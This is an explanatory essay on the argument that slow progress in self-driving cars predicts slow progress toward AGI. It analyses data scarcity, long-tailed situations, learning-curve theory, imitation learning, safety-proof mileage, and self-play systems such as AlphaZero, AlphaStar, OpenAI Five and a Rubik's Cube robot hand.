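# Does success at driving predict success at harder tasks? The data-scarcity argument in AI forecasting

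## The argument from driving to harder tasks, and the ideas it uses

The argument from driving uses the history of self-driving cars to judge how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do most human work. Engineers have worked on self-driving cars since the 1980s and companies have spent many billions of dollars on them, yet progress has been far slower than the people in charge expected, even though most adults can drive. If machines that learn from data had this much trouble with driving, the argument goes, they will have more trouble with work that is less regular. On this view, forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a person) within a few years are much too early.

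Written out in steps:

1. Driving is routine and rule-bound. Lanes, signs and rules of priority settle most of what a driver has to do.
2. The companies working on it had huge datasets and large budgets.
3. It still took much longer than its promoters promised.
4. Most valuable work has less data, more rare situations and less structure than driving.
5. So methods that struggled with driving will struggle more with most valuable work.

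*AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reproduces a list of missed promises about self-driving cars from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. In 2015 Musk predicted "complete autonomy" by 2017, and in 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, had also been too optimistic. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a ride around Palo Alto in roughly 2014, in a car from Waymo, now Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. The drive was more or less perfect, and Karpathy thought the finished product was close.

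He attributes the delay to the consequences of failure. When a mistake can injure someone, a demonstration is easy to build but a product is very hard. This somewhat weakens the argument. If driving took so long because the required standard was so high, a task that looks harder might take less time if its mistakes have minor consequences.

### A low bar and a lower bound

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) made this argument in the comments on *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*. Another reader had objected that a machine could automate human labour without learning as efficiently as a human does, and cited Waymo's published safety data. Bouchard replied that safety is only one part of competence, since a parked car is perfectly safe. Waymo keeps to a chosen operating area (the streets, weather and hours in which a driverless service may run), has people who can help remotely and, Bouchard believes,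 employs engineers to handle local peculiarities one at a time. Bouchard argued that if the cars could replace drivers everywhere, somebody would be making a fortune from it. Driving ought to be "a low bar", because people find it repetitive and not very complex. Bouchard concluded that if methods that need so much data and cope badly with novelty cannot master driving, then science, journalism, management and social work must be further off.

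The commercial part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Bouchard says the technology itself prevents mass deployment, and cites Karpathy in support. But Karpathy told Patel that there are few Waymo cars because they are not yet economical, and a car can drive well and still cost too much. When Patel pressed him, Karpathy also said he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system.

The bigger weakness is in the word "low". Bouchard ranks tasks by how hard people find them, but the fact that people find a task tedious is poor evidence that it is easy for a machine. People find driving dull partly because they can already see, judge distances and guess what a pedestrian is about to do before they learn to drive, while a machine has to acquire all of these abilities. Roboticists call the general pattern Moravec's paradox, meaning that what humans do without effort is often hardest for machines.

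Brooks's argument looks similar but rests on different logic. People can drive, so a machine with human-level general intelligence could drive too, but driving does not need general intelligence. AGI therefore cannot arrive before machines can drive. Brooks told one reader that the argument compares a set with a strict superset of it, so it requires no claim about data. It also implies nothing about any particular job. A program that wrote excellent software but could not park a car would seriously weaken Bouchard's version without affecting Brooks's.

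The lower bound becomes unreliable when someone turns it into a date. An engineer's estimate of when cars will drive anywhere is based on how long car companies will take using their own methods. If AGI came earlier by some other route, it would be able to drive, and the engineer's estimate would be wrong. The bound also depends on the definition of AGI, because some people use the term only for work done at a computer, which excludes driving.

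### Three claims in one premise

The phrase "less data, more rare situations and less structure" describes three problems, and a task can have any one of them without the others.

Data scarcity means having too few recorded examples of the right kind for a system to learn a task to the required standard. Winding the clock in a village church is a task with scarce data because nobody has ever filmed it, even though the same person makes the same dozen movements in the same room every week and surprises are rare.

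A postal service that reads handwritten addresses has the reverse problem. It has an enormous stock of past envelopes, and their layout is nearly fixed, but unusual addresses keep arriving, such as ones with a renamed street, the postcode of the recipient's last house, or a nickname in place of a surname. These belong to the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the cases a system has to handle.

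An unstructured environment is a setting without fixed rules, markings or layout, such as a home, as opposed to a road or a game board. A watch that counts steps on a beach operates in an unstructured environment, because there is no path and the ground varies from place to place. But one volunteer can record several thousand steps in an hour, and few of them will be unusual.

The remedies also differ. Someone can film the clock-winder. Collecting more ordinary envelopes does little to help with the unusual ones, and it works better for the post office to pass those to a clerk. The watch needs recordings from many kinds of ground, or someone can lay a path if the owner of the setting agrees.

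Driving has a great deal of data and a fairly structured environment, but it is hard because of its long tail of rare situations. Slow progress on driving is therefore good evidence that rare situations are difficult, but only indirect evidence about scarce data, since the car companies had plenty of it. The argument from driving to data-poor work has to be that if developers struggled with plenty of data, they will struggle more with little. That is reasonable when the data-poor task also has a long tail, but it fails for tasks without one, such as the church clock.

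### How the systems learn

How much data counts as enough depends on the method of learning.

Imitation learning trains a system to copy the recorded actions of humans or other experts. For a car, the recordings pair camera footage with the driver's actions, and training adjusts a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of tunable numbers) until it steers and brakes much as the driver did. The method works badly in positions that good drivers seldom get into, such as halfway over a lane line after the network makes a small error.

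Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system makes many attempts, a scoring rule gives better attempts a higher numerical reward, and training makes those attempts more likely. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, treats this as a way of turning computing power into data. It adds that the method works only if the system already has some chance of finding a right answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

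Pretraining means training on a large general dataset before training on the task itself. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then learn particular tasks. Karpathy gave Patel an example of what happens without pretraining. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on a project to train agents, mostly by trial and error, to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Rewards came too rarely for the agents to learn anything. The agents that developers now build on top of language models are much more competent.

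Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. For example, a self-driving car trained only on data from dry, sunny suburbs encounters distribution shift the first time it drives in snow. Testing it in other dry, sunny suburbs would not reveal any problems it has driving in snow.

Sample efficiency is how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are far more sample-efficient than AI systems. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the practice a teenager needs to learn to drive at about 20 hours. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* puts it at under 100 hours, and compares this with the millions of hours that Waymo's vehicles had logged while the company was still working toward driving on highways and in snow.

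The teenager has already spent sixteen years looking at things and moving around, which could also count as training data. *The data black hole* includes those years and still finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data. That seems too high for Waymo's road driving, counted in hours. Sixteen years contain roughly 93,000 waking hours, so a few million hours of driving is tens of times more. Including Tesla's much larger fleet or simulated driving would raise the ratio. There is a gap on any of these counts, but including childhood shrinks it by a factor of several thousand.

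### Is missing data a wall or a price?

Even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency would not help if there were no relevant examples to learn from. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that for most work there are almost none. He is asking whether automated AI research would quickly lead to systems that outdo people at everything, and he does not use cars as evidence, but he makes a very strong form of the data-scarcity claim. Most text about a job describes it, comments on it or gives advice, and seldom records the steps somebody took to do it. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games.

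Reed treats programming as an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. He asks how far AI programming would have got if the internet had never existed, and guesses that replacing the missing data would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other tasks are now where programming would have been without the internet.

Reed does not expect simulation to make up for the missing data. A simulator needs a way to tell good work from bad, and in much of the economy the quality of work depends on what customers, voters or opponents will do, which nobody knows in advance. He concedes that his claim about what data the AI companies hold is partly a guess.

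*The data black hole* also describes these systems as inefficient learners but reaches a milder conclusion. Even after pretraining, each new skill takes worked examples and marking schemes from hundreds of human experts. This would be an absurd way to educate a person, but a developer trains a model once and then runs it in billions of sessions, so the expense per use can be tiny, and much of office work consists of tasks that many people do. The essay expresses doubt about jobs that bring problems far from any training data every day, including software engineering. This conflicts less with Reed's exception than it might seem, since writing code is only part of an engineer's job.

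Reed himself expects the missing data to become available once businesses use AI systems and record what happens. So the disagreement is about how long collecting the data will take and who will pay for it. People were already driving, so cars with cameras could record the task during ordinary trips, an advantage few other tasks share.

### The opposite inference

Other people find the same history encouraging. Driving once seemed too messy for a machine, and Waymo now carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The method was to put a fleet on the road, record what it encountered, train neural networks on the recordings, find the failures and train again. They argue that robots and office software can be trained the same way, so the method should work for them too. The reader who objected to Bouchard's post argued roughly this, saying that the approach had automated a significant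 kind of labour with some investment, and that nobody had needed to build AGI first.

Both inferences assume that driving is representative. They also place tasks on a single scale of difficulty, though neither the pessimist nor the optimist has shown that there is one. The pessimist puts driving near the easy end and concludes that most tasks are harder, while the optimist considers it typical or hard and concludes that whatever solved it could solve most other tasks.

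The conversation between Patel and Karpathy shows how hard it is to rank tasks on a single scale of difficulty. Karpathy argued that serious software, like driving, can do great harm when it fails, since one error can expose the personal details of millions of people. Patel countered with the common explanation that driving took so long to automate because its failures are so harmful. He said that a human driver makes a mistake about once in seven years, and that a coding assistant held to that standard would be much harder to release. Karpathy answered that software is in some ways the harder problem, because driving is one occupation among thousands and software engineering is broader.

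Patel relayed another common objection to the comparison, that much of the decade of delay in self-driving went to basic perception and common sense, which pretrained models now already have. Karpathy was not sure how much of this the models really provide, and thought they still had many gaps. He mostly conceded that the economics differ, since another copy of a program costs little while another taxi requires a whole car, and that automation should spread much faster in work done entirely on a computer than in work that involves the physical world.

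Office work looks easier than driving in some respects and harder in others, so "harder than driving" is ambiguous unless one says in what respect. Five features matter most in making a comparison.

| Feature | What it measures | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | How many recorded examples exist, of the kind a system needs | Very large, because ordinary drivers produce it |
| Cheapness of feedback | What it costs to find out whether an action was right | Cheap for a normal trip, expensive for rare dangers that nobody can stage on a public road |
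| Cost of a mistake | How much harm one error does | High, up to death |
| Availability of a fallback | Whether the system can stop or hand over to a person without much harm | Often good in a city street, worse at speed |
| Variety of situations | How many different circumstances the system must handle | Common rules, with a long tail of exceptions |

These features are not independent. When feedback is easy to get, it can stand in for recorded data, because a system can generate its own examples by trial and error. A good fallback makes mistakes less harmful, provided that the system can detect cases it can't handle, which is how the post office can automate envelope handling. The occupations on Bouchard's list of harder ones also look less alike when compared on these features. An editor can catch a journalist's error before anyone reads it, while a social worker's error may take years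 to come to light.

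## How rare situations limit a system that learns from examples

Of the five features, variety of situations is the easiest to quantify. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) does so with a very simple learner that stores every situation it has met, along with the right response. If a situation comes up again, the learner gives the stored response. It has no answer for a new situation, which Hutter counts as an error. The error rate is therefore the probability that the next situation is new.

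### The cost of a long tail

We can rank the situations from most to least common and assume that the k-th has a probability proportional to k^(-a), where a is greater than 1. (If a were 1 or less, the probabilities of an endless list would add up to infinity.) Statisticians call this a Zipf distribution, and word counts in ordinary text come close to one. A smaller a gives a heavier tail, meaning rare situations make up more of the total probability.

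After n examples, the learner has probably met any situation whose probability is above 1/n. Those are the situations ranked up to about n^(1/a). At a = 2, for instance, 10,000 examples cover roughly the hundred most common situations and few of the others. The chance of meeting something new is the combined probability of everything further down the list. Adding up k^(-a) from rank K onwards gives a total proportional to K^(-(a-1)), and putting n^(1/a) in place of K gives:

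chance that the next situation is new ≈ c × n^(-(a-1)/a)

Here c is a constant close to 1. Hutter's exact calculation gives the same exponent. It adds up, over all situations, the probability that a situation is absent from the first n examples and then appears in the next one. To cut the chance of meeting a new situation by a factor of ten, a developer has to multiply the data by 10^(a/(a-1)).

| a | Data needed to halve the chance | Data needed to cut it tenfold | Chance after 10,000 examples | Chance after a billion examples |
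|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 100 times as much | about 1% | about 0.003% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times | about 5% | about 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 10^11 times | about 50% | about 18% |

At a = 1.1, a system with a billion examples would still encounter something new almost one time in five, and no budget could buy a hundred billion times more data. At a = 2, the same system would hardly ever encounter anything new. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much smaller a is for messier work than for driving, and the claim that such work has "more rare situations" is too vague to support a forecast.

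Developers can estimate the exponent a from data they already have. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) analyses the Good-Turing method, which takes the share of examples that are still the only one of their kind as an estimate of the chance that the next will be new. The method is reliable when the tail is heavy. The same work estimates a from the share of distinct situations that have appeared exactly once, which approaches 1/a. If half of them have appeared only once, a is about 2. If ten in eleven have, it is about 1.1. Deciding what counts as the same situation is difficult. A left turn across traffic could be one situation, or many thousands if every combination of weather, light and oncoming vehicles is counted separately.

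Inferring a long tail from slow progress is also risky. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, proves the same formula and notes that researchers had already found it in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work. But he shows that two other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, one of them a mixture of learners who improve at different speeds. A slow fall in a self-driving car's error rate is therefore consistent with a long tail but does not prove that there is one.

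If the list of situations is finite and all m of them are equally common, the error in Hutter's model falls as e^(-n/m), far faster than any curve in the table. If some situations are more common than others, the fall still becomes exponential once the learner has met nearly all of them. Hutter saw a hint of this in the first 20,469 words of a book, where the curve followed the power law for a while and then dropped below it. A developer who restricts where a system may operate is trying to shorten the list of situations it can meet.

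The other change accounts for harm, because Hutter's formula counts every new situation equally, but a rare situation on the road may be much more dangerous than a common one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives rarity and importance separate exponents. If a situation's contribution to the total error (its frequency times the harm it does) falls as k^(-b), the error falls as n^(-(b-1)/a). Suppose a = 2 and harm grows with the square root of the rank, so that b = 1.5. A tenfold cut in harm then takes 10,000 times the data, compared with 100 times if every situation were equally harmful.

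### Why a good learner has to memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a reason to take Hutter's learner more seriously as a model of a neural network, although it only memorises and so seems unlike one. He wanted to explain why the best image classifiers fit nearly all their training examples, including the mislabelled ones, when standard theory treated this as a fault.

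He models each class as a mixture of many small groups. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, camera angle and background. Suppose a training set of n pictures contains exactly one picture from a certain group. The group might have a frequency of around 1/n, in which case it may well appear again, or it might be an outlier that will almost never recur. The classifier can't tell which from a single picture. Memorising an outlier gains nothing, but failing to memorise an example from the more common kind of group lowers accuracy on that whole group, so the best policy is to memorise both. In a long-tailed dataset, groups with a frequency near 1/n make up a substantial share of the data.

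Feldman calls a training example memorised if a model trained with it is much more likely to give it its recorded label than a model trained without it. He works through a case with 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 possible items, where the kth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the samples are items that appear only once. With ten equally common labels, even the best possible learner gets about 15% of new cases wrong, and a learner that does not fit the items seen only once has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

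Feldman points to differentially private training as evidence. This limits how much any one example can affect the result and so prevents memorising in his sense. In results he cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. These results are suggestive, but private training also adds noise, which would lower accuracy somewhat anyway.

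The theory applies to rare examples whose labels the learner cannot work out from the rest of the data. It is harder to say how much real data fits that description. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a second proof that a learner must memorise one-off examples to be highly accurate, but calls it unclear whether such results carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can be more useful than Feldman's account implies, because a model can put together what it has memorised to handle combinations it has never seen.

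### Rare concepts in pretrained models

Two studies measured how large pretrained models handle rare material. The models are now several generations old, so the figures are out of date, but the pattern is still relevant to the formula.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest version of BLOOM, an open language model, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

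Rare questions might just be harder, so the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the first run, so those documents were probably the cause of the higher accuracy. The document counts are rough, because only about 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample were useful for answering the question.

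In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models that connect images and text. Across 34 models and 4,029 concepts, performance on a concept rose by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in its frequency in the training data. The trend held when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images.

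Hutter's learner needs only one example of a situation, but these models needed far more. If a learner needs m examples before it can handle a situation, the dividing line moves from a probability of 1/n to m/n, and n/m replaces n in the formula. If m is 1,000, reaching any given level of performance takes 1,000 times as much data, but each further tenfold cut in error still multiplies the data needed by the same factor as before.

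Collecting more data of the same kind is an inefficient fix. Both groups found that separately collected web datasets are largely alike in what is common and what is rare. A developer can instead seek out rare cases, and Novikov calculates when this helps. His example has four situations, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A learner with twenty examples drawn at random in those proportions can expect to handle 97.6% of what it meets, while one whose examples come from all four situations equally often can expect to handle 99.7%. With only two examples, the natural proportions do better than equal ones, but it is best to leave out the two rarest situations altogether. To seek out rare situations, the developer must already know what they are, which is easy in this example but very hard in driving.

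### How copying errors compound

In the examples so far, the learner has had no effect on which situations arise. A system that acts can cause its own distribution shift, as when the car that learned by copying strays halfway over a lane line. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that these errors compound because each can lead to others.

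Suppose that in familiar situations a copying system makes a wrong move with probability e at each step, and that in the worst case every move after the first mistake is wrong too. In a task of T steps, a mistake at the first step makes all T steps wrong, a mistake at the second makes T - 1 wrong, and so on, so the expected number of wrong steps is about e × T²/2. This reasoning underlies a bound by Ross and Bagnell that grows with the square of the number of steps. If e is 0.001, a task of 100 steps has about 5 wrong steps on average, and a task of 200 steps has about 19.

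Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The learner attempts the task, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on the enlarged dataset and tries again. After enough rounds, the training data include the situations the learner's own mistakes typically lead to, and the bound grows only in proportion to T. In the example, that is about 0.1 wrong steps in 100, and 0.2 in 200. The expert has to stay available, though, and the mistakes have to be recoverable, since advice on how to drive after a collision can't undo it.

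The quadratic figure is a worst case, and errors do less damage in many tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that plain copying need not deteriorate with task length as the older bound allows if the system is trained with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to what the expert did. This result holds under conditions that include keeping the total at stake in the whole task fixed as the number of steps grows. A system that copies may therefore be able to finish some long tasks, but a small error rate per step on recorded examples is weak evidence that it can.

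### Learning to drive safely and proving it

A system may learn a task well enough long before anyone can show that it has. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to prove they were no more deadly than human drivers.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If an autonomous car has exactly that death rate, the probability that it covers n miles without a death is (1 - 0.0000000109)^n. For a clean record to count as proof at the 95% confidence level, this probability has to be down to 5%, so that a car no safer than a human would have had only one chance in twenty of such luck. Solving for n:

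n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

To show that their death rate matches that of human drivers, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about seventy times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show a matching injury rate.

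A car that could handle every possible situation from its first day would still need the same 275 million miles to prove it was safe, because the calculation doesn't involve learning. The argument from driving counts the years between a promising demonstration and a finished product, but some of those years may have gone into gathering proof, and they are weak evidence of how hard driving is to learn. A translation agency that accepts one bad page in a hundred needs only about 300 good pages in a row to reach the same level of confidence.

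The RAND figure is also open to dispute. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher objected that the calculation ignores everything except the miles driven. Developers have reasons to trust a car before it reaches the road, he argued, and he and his colleagues prefer to ask how much road driving adds to that trust. He still finds such calculations useful for challenging poorly supported claims of great safety. They are generous in one respect, because they assume that nothing changes during the test. A company that retrains its software every few weeks can't simply count the old miles towards the new version.

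### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation assumes that the learner must learn each situation separately, from examples of that situation, and get it right the first time, but each of these assumptions can be false.

Situations share structure, so a driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway can still steer around one. Novikov says his model does not include this kind of generalisation, and Hutter calls his own model unrealistic for deep learning. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, do include shared structure. They generated artificial data by replacing a label with a group of symbols, then replacing each symbol with another group, and so on, according to fixed rules. With ten labels, ten symbols at each level, ten rules per symbol and three rounds of replacement by pairs, there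 are 100 million possible sequences. A system that memorises would have to see every one, but by their formula a deep network that works out the rules needs on the order of 10,000 examples.

They then made some of the rules rare. When the task was to recover the label, the old exponent came back, with *a* now describing how rare the rules were, and the decline began only after a large initial number of examples. When the task was to predict the next symbol, which is how language models train, the large-scale rate of improvement depended only on the structure, not on *a*. So structure can shrink the list enormously, but whether the tail still matters depends on the task. Nobody knows which of these two tasks, if either, driving or office work more closely resembles.

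Pretraining is simpler to account for. If it is equivalent to n₀ examples of the task, then n + n₀ replaces n, much as a teenager learning to drive already has the experience of childhood. At a = 1.5, pretraining equivalent to a billion examples would reduce the chance of something new to about 0.1% before the developer recorded any examples. But the exponent is the same, so reaching 0.01% would take the equivalent of a trillion. The calculation also assumes that the pretraining data contain the task's rare situations in the right proportions. For situations that never appear in the data, n₀ is zero, unless pretraining has taught the model rules that cover them.

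A system that can stop and ask for help makes fewer errors without learning anything more. Hutter's learner can detect when it is stuck, but his error rate doesn't take this into account. If a system recognises a share r of the new situations it meets and gets help with them, its error rate is the formula multiplied by 1 - r. At a = 1.5 and 10,000 examples, about 5% of situations are new. If the system recognises nine in ten of these, its error rate drops to 0.5%, an improvement that would otherwise take 1,000 times the data, but somebody has to answer a question in nearly one case out of twenty. Each answer also gives the system an example that it lacked. This method fails when the system is confidently wrong or when there is no time to ask.

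A system can look up the answers to questions of fact. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model answering from memory would need between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters to do well on rare questions, thousands to millions of times as many as BLOOM has. When they gave much smaller models the right paragraph from Wikipedia, accuracy improved dramatically, most of all on the rare questions. Ordinary keyword search also helped, though it too was a little less reliable on rare facts. The size estimate was reasonable for a model working from memory, but it would have been a poor guide to what a model with a search engine could do.

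Many tasks also allow more than one try. If each attempt at a new situation succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then t attempts multiply the error rate by (1 - s)^t. At a 30% chance of success, five attempts leave about 17% of the original errors. The exponent doesn't change, but extra attempts are often much easier to get than extra data. The attempts are rarely independent, though, because a system that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it the same way each time. Something also has to pick out the successful attempt, and Zhao and Ren note that this checking limits what repeated attempts can achieve. A programmer can run tests after every attempt and discard the failures, but a car that misjudges a gap in traffic may not get another attempt.

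## From board games to a robot hand

In a board game, a learning system can produce its own data. The first version of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go world champion in 2016, studied 30 million expert moves and then improved by playing against itself, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and no human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that it beat the earlier program 100–0 after about five million games against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, presented this as a way to learn without human data when such data is too expensive, unreliable or unavailable. If the approach worked for every task, data scarcity would hardly matter.

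### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero is a more general version that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. A neural network takes a position as input and gives two outputs: a probability p for each move, and a prediction v of the final result, from -1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
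2. Before each move, the program simulates 800 lines of play from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to promising positions so far, or that it has seldom tried.
3. It then picks a move at random, in proportion to how often it tried each one. Call these proportions π.
4. When the game ends, the program applies the rules and records the result z as -1, 0 or +1.
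5. Training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π. The next games use the adjusted network.

Apart from a small penalty that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large, the quantity that training reduces is:

(z - v)² - Σ π log p

The squared term measures how wrong the predicted result was, and the sum is lowest when the network's probabilities match the proportions from the search.

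The loop improves play because looking ahead usually gives a better move than the network's first guess. Training brings that guess closer to what the search found, so the next search has a better starting point.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 220,000, so AlphaZero needed roughly two hundred times as much practice. Its sample efficiency was terrible, but this hardly mattered because it could play games so quickly.

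*Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one design could master three such different games, since the strongest chess and shogi programs had been built around their own game. Silver and colleagues still trained a separate network for each game, so the training procedure carried over from Go to chess, but each network had to learn its game from scratch.

### Why the practice was cheap

Two conditions made this possible. A computer can simulate the game exactly, and it can score the result.

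The simulator has to be exact because the program relies on it so heavily. At 800 simulated lines per move and about 80 moves per game, 44 million games of chess take nearly three trillion lines. If the simulator had contained a small error, such as letting a pawn move backwards, the search would probably have found it and training would have built a strategy on it, so the program would have excelled at a game with the wrong rules.

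The score is a checkable reward, meaning that a computer can calculate it quickly and reliably. If an expert had spent one minute judging each of the 44 million games, the judging would have taken about 370 years of full-time work. Mathematical proofs and computer programs can also have checkable rewards, but most office work does not.

When both conditions hold, the number of examples depends mainly on the computing budget. As with DAgger, the learner also practises in the positions its own mistakes lead to, but it doesn't need an expert.

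### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. A computer can still run the game and determine who won, so both conditions hold, but self-play alone was not enough.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why trial and error can fail to find a better strategy. At each step a player has about 10^26 possible actions. Suppose a system has learned to fight with ground troops, but aircraft might be better. Using aircraft well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, and a clumsy attempt makes the system lose more often, so it goes back to ground troops.

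DeepMind's AlphaStar got past this with human data. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) reports that the system first learned to copy 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then a smaller set by even stronger players. Such recordings were easy to get. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) puts the number of publicly available games at about 20 million. During the trial-and-error stage, AlphaStar also received rewards for following strategies from human games and penalties for straying too far from what it had learned by copying.

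Copying human games alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and 44 days of reinforcement learning raised that to 99.8%. Vinyals and colleagues also tested a simplified version, which scored 1,540 with all the human data and 149 with none. On the same scale, a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418.

AlphaStar also had a huge amount of simulated practice. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) quotes a figure of up to 200 years of play per agent for a 14-day training run, which was much shorter than the final one. DeepMind trained a league of agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. In StarCraft, strategy A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A, so an agent that played only against its latest self could cycle through those strategies forever.

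The restrictions on AlphaStar mostly made the contest fairer. It could act only at a limited rate and had to move a camera around the map, and DeepMind (2019) says it played on the same maps and under the same conditions as people. But its opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not measure how well it would perform against people who could play it repeatedly and look for flaws.

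OpenAI took a different approach with Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned from self-play without copying human games. A match involves about 20,000 decisions, so it is hard to tell from the final result which of them were good. To help with this, people who knew the game designed extra rewards for things like collecting resources, so the system still used human knowledge.

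OpenAI also simplified the game. The system could play only 17 of the 117 characters, and the team removed several items that let a player control extra units. Hand-written rules set the order in which characters bought equipment. The network received the positions and health of units as numbers, so it did not have to interpret a screen.

OpenAI Five practised for the equivalent of about 40,000 years. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 public games played over four days. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without those games, it still won about 99%, though 29 teams beat it.

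Berner and colleagues expected the methods to work on any two-sided contest that a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of times at once. That is a bold claim, but it excludes nearly all physical work, because nobody has such a simulator for it.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

OpenAI was already trying the same methods on a physical machine. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube without dropping it. An ordinary program worked out the sequence of turns, and the hand was trained only to carry them out.

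All the training took place in simulation, because practice on a real hand is slow and wears out the parts. The team knew that their simulator was inaccurate, so they trained on many slightly different versions of it. They varied the size and weight of the cube, the friction, the delay before the motors responded and gravity, which ended up ranging from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is about 9.8). They also varied the lighting, colours and camera angles. If the range is wide enough, the real world may be close enough to one of the variations for the system to work.

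An algorithm called automatic domain randomisation chose how much to vary the simulation's properties. It started with a single simulation based on measurements of the real hand. From time to time it set one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and measured how well the hand did. It widened the range if the hand did well and narrowed it if the hand did badly. Training therefore became harder as the system improved.

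The network also had a memory, which let it adapt during a trial. In simulated tests, turning the whole cube over took about 5.6 seconds the first time and about 4 seconds later. When the researchers wiped the memory halfway through, the hand slowed and then sped up again, which suggests it had been learning how that particular cube behaved.

By the end, the system had the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The team tested each version ten times on the real hand, using the same scramble each time. Solving it took 43 moves, made up of 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 turns of the whole cube. The team counted a trial as half successful after 22 moves, which is enough to solve a puzzle that needs 15 quarter-turns.

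| Training | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Average successful moves | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic variation, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic variation, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic variation, months, widest range | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
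| Same as the row above | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The full scramble needs more turns than almost any other starting position. The test also had only ten trials, and two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

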